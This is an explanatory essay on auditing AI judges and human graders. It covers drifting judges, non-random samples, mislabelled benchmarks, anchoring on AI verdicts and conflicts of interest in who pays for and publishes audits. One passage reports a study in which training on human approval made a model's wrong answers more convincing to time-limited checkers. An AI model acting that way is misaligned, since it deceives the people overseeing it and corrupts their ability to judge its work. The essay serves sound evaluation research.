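An audit describes one judge grading one system's work. Companies often keep a fixed set of human-labelled answers and rerun the judge on it from time to time. If the verdicts differ, the company knows the judge has changed. But as Li points out, this check can't detect a change in grading caused by a new system's answers, because the fixed set doesn't contain any.

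The direction of the change may be predictable. In Li's data, the judges were more likely to accept failed patches from more capable agents. The same pattern appeared in a later test with eight versions of another agent, although on the same 250 tasks. If this holds more widely, a judge that was strict enough for last year's agents will accept too many failed patches from this year's, making it less reliable for checking whether the new agents are better.

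*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) recommends that people keep checking live conversations alongside the fixed set. It also advises developers to keep dated versions of their human labels and recheck them, since the written standard may change too.

### Single grades and samples that aren't random

Correcting an average doesn't show which grades were wrong. With the judge that accepts 90% of A's good answers and 30% of its bad ones, an accepted answer from A has an 82% chance of being good, and one from B has a 69% chance. A pupil or author who wants to know whether a particular grade is right needs a person to check that piece of work.

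Choi and colleagues illustrate how much depends on random selection. Suppose people grade 400 of 10,000 answers and find 55% of them good. If we assume nothing about how they chose the 400, the true share could be anything from 2.2% to 98.2%, because the other 9,600 might all be bad or all be good. Random selection makes such extremes very unlikely and narrows the range to about 50% to 60%.

Many checks don't meet this condition. Zhang and colleagues note that reviewers usually concentrate on fluent or important answers and leave weak ones unread. Schools in Texas chose which tests to send for rescoring, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that a model had struggled with. These checks can still find faults, but the error rates they find don't apply to the rest of the items.

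A common shortcut is to check only the answers that the judge accepted. If the judge accepts 660 of model A's 1,000 answers and people find that 120 of the 660 are bad, that leaves 540 good answers, or 54%. But if the judge also rejected 60 good answers that nobody rechecked, the true rate is 60%.

### When the human labels are wrong

All of these methods treat the human label as the standard, so mistakes in the labels go straight into the result. Choi and colleagues apply the pass-rate formula to people. Suppose human graders accept 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and 60% of the answers are good. They will accept

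0.95 × 60% + 0.20 × 40% = 65%

A larger audit would make the 65% figure more precise but wouldn't correct it. To correct it, the auditor has to learn the graders' own error rates, which requires a smaller set of items with more reliable verdicts, such as verdicts that several experts agreed on after discussion. Without those rates, a single label per item isn't enough to work out the true score.

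Wrong labels can be common even in widely used tests. The human check in *Hard or Mislabeled?* found that about 36% of the labels in ImageNet-Hard are wrong. For the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of apparent errors were on pictures whose labels a reviewer or the AI judges had flagged, so many of those answers may have been correct.

Mistakes that human graders share with the judge are the hardest to notice. Suppose 20 of 100 bad answers are polished enough to fool both the judge and the graders, and both reject the other 80. The judge rejected every answer the graders called bad, so its measured specificity is 100%, but its true specificity is 80%. Adding more graders won't help if the same polish fools them.

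An audit of paper reviews may have no settled answer to compare them with. In 2014 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted a little under a quarter of the papers, and random decisions at that rate would have produced disagreement on about 35%. More than half the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

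NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, when the conference was more than five times as large. The two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and one would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

If two committees disagree on 26% of papers, at least one must be wrong about each of those papers, assuming that a right decision exists. Their average error rate is therefore at least 13%. An AI reviewer that always made the right decision would disagree with a typical committee on at least 13% of papers, and would appear to be wrong each time. So agreement with one committee is a poor measure of an AI reviewer. Auditors can still compare that agreement with the agreement between two committees, but this can show only whether the AI agrees with a committee about as often as two committees agree with each other.

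A disagreement between a person and an AI judge can also mean that the instructions were unclear. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* recommends sending each disagreement to a reviewer who decides whether to correct the label, the judge or the written standard. This avoids assuming that the person was right, but it misses the mistakes that both made, so an auditor should also check a sample of the agreements.

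### Seeing the AI's verdict first

An audit needs an independent opinion, and people who have seen the AI's verdict may not give one. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a 2025 experiment on AI-assisted labelling, crowd workers assigned topics to 200 quotations from two collections, with five people labelling each quotation. Some worked alone and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama. Those who saw suggestions adopted many of them, which changed the overall mix of labels. Models then scored higher against these labels than against labels people had chosen alone.

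The judge's mistakes become part of the standard for checking it, which is the error an audit is meant to prevent. The workers who saw suggestions weren't faster, but they felt more confident.

When auditors can see the AI's labels, their own labels are most at risk where the AI is wrong. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) cites an experiment in which showing people an AI's labels made them less accurate on the items the AI had got wrong.

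A much smaller test in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) seemed more reassuring. Two people checked an AI's emotion labels for 40 short texts, and their agreement with the AI and with each other was between 70% and 80%. When they worked without seeing the AI's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the job took about 50% longer, so the researchers showed the labels for the next 160 texts. But two people and 40 texts are too few to rule out a harmful effect from showing the labels, and high agreement with labels people can already see is weak evidence that the labels are right.

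Hiding the verdicts is a simple precaution. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) hid the judge's scores and the models' names from the people who labelled its examples. It used 540 examples to improve the judge's instructions and kept another 108 to test the result. The separate test set matters because a judge will agree unusually well with the labels its instructions were fitted to.

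Hiding the official verdict doesn't stop graders from asking a chatbot themselves. AI models may have supplied about a third of the criticisms in the reviews posted for ICLR 2027, which suggests how easily this could happen. An auditor who hires graders online should assume that some will use a chatbot and check for it.

### Work the auditor can't judge

Sometimes people can't tell whether an answer is right in the time they have. Li cites a study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing. People in the study had a few minutes to check each answer. After the training, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions on long texts and 18 for programming tasks, although the model had become no better at either.

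This weakens even a simple audit. If people find no errors in 300 random items, the usual upper limit on the error rate is 1%. But if they recognise only one error in five, the true rate could be as high as 5%. The auditor can estimate the share of errors people recognise by planting known errors among the items, as the AAAI-26 organisers did to test their AI reviewer. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the estimate could be too high.

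More time, better tools and specialist graders all help, but they raise the cost of each label. Even specialists make mistakes on very hard material. FrontierMath, for example, has errors in 42% of its problems. For such material, a small audit by highly qualified people is more useful than a large one by graders who can only judge whether an answer looks plausible.

### Who draws, pays and publishes

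The guarantee of a random audit also depends on who controls the audit. A developer that draws its own sample can leave out inconvenient items. Suppose half the answers in a set are good, and the developer removes a tenth of the set by dropping only bad answers. Now 56% of the remaining answers are good, and even a random audit of them will give an estimate of about 56%.

A safer procedure takes four steps:

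1. The developer gives the auditor every item and every verdict, so that it can't change them later.
2. The auditor draws the sample with a random number that nobody could have known in advance, such as one based on a public lottery.
3. People label the sample without seeing the verdicts or the names of the systems.
4. The auditor publishes the result, the number of items and any missing labels, whatever the result is.

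Fixing the analysis plan in advance is also worth little unless outsiders can confirm when it was written. Li wrote the plan before collecting the main verdicts but kept it in a private repository, and acknowledges that this is weaker than a public record with an independent date.

Payment can affect an auditor's findings even when the method is sound. The best evidence comes from outside AI. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues published a two-year experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories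 reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

An AI developer could similarly pay a fixed fee into a fund and let someone else choose the auditor. At present, developers often have closer ties to the evaluation of their own systems. Cambium built the Texas scoring engine and also supplied the analysis of its accuracy, and OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark used to compare its models with others.

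An auditor's right to publish matters because a company that can suppress results can release only the most favorable ones. With 400 items per audit, a developer that commissioned five audits of the same system and released only the best would gain about three points on average by chance. When an evaluator needs the developer's approval to publish, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, readers can't know about evaluations that never received approval. A contract that lets the auditor publish without permission, after a short delay to remove security details, would solve most of this problem. A public list that records each audit when it begins would let readers see which ones were never published.
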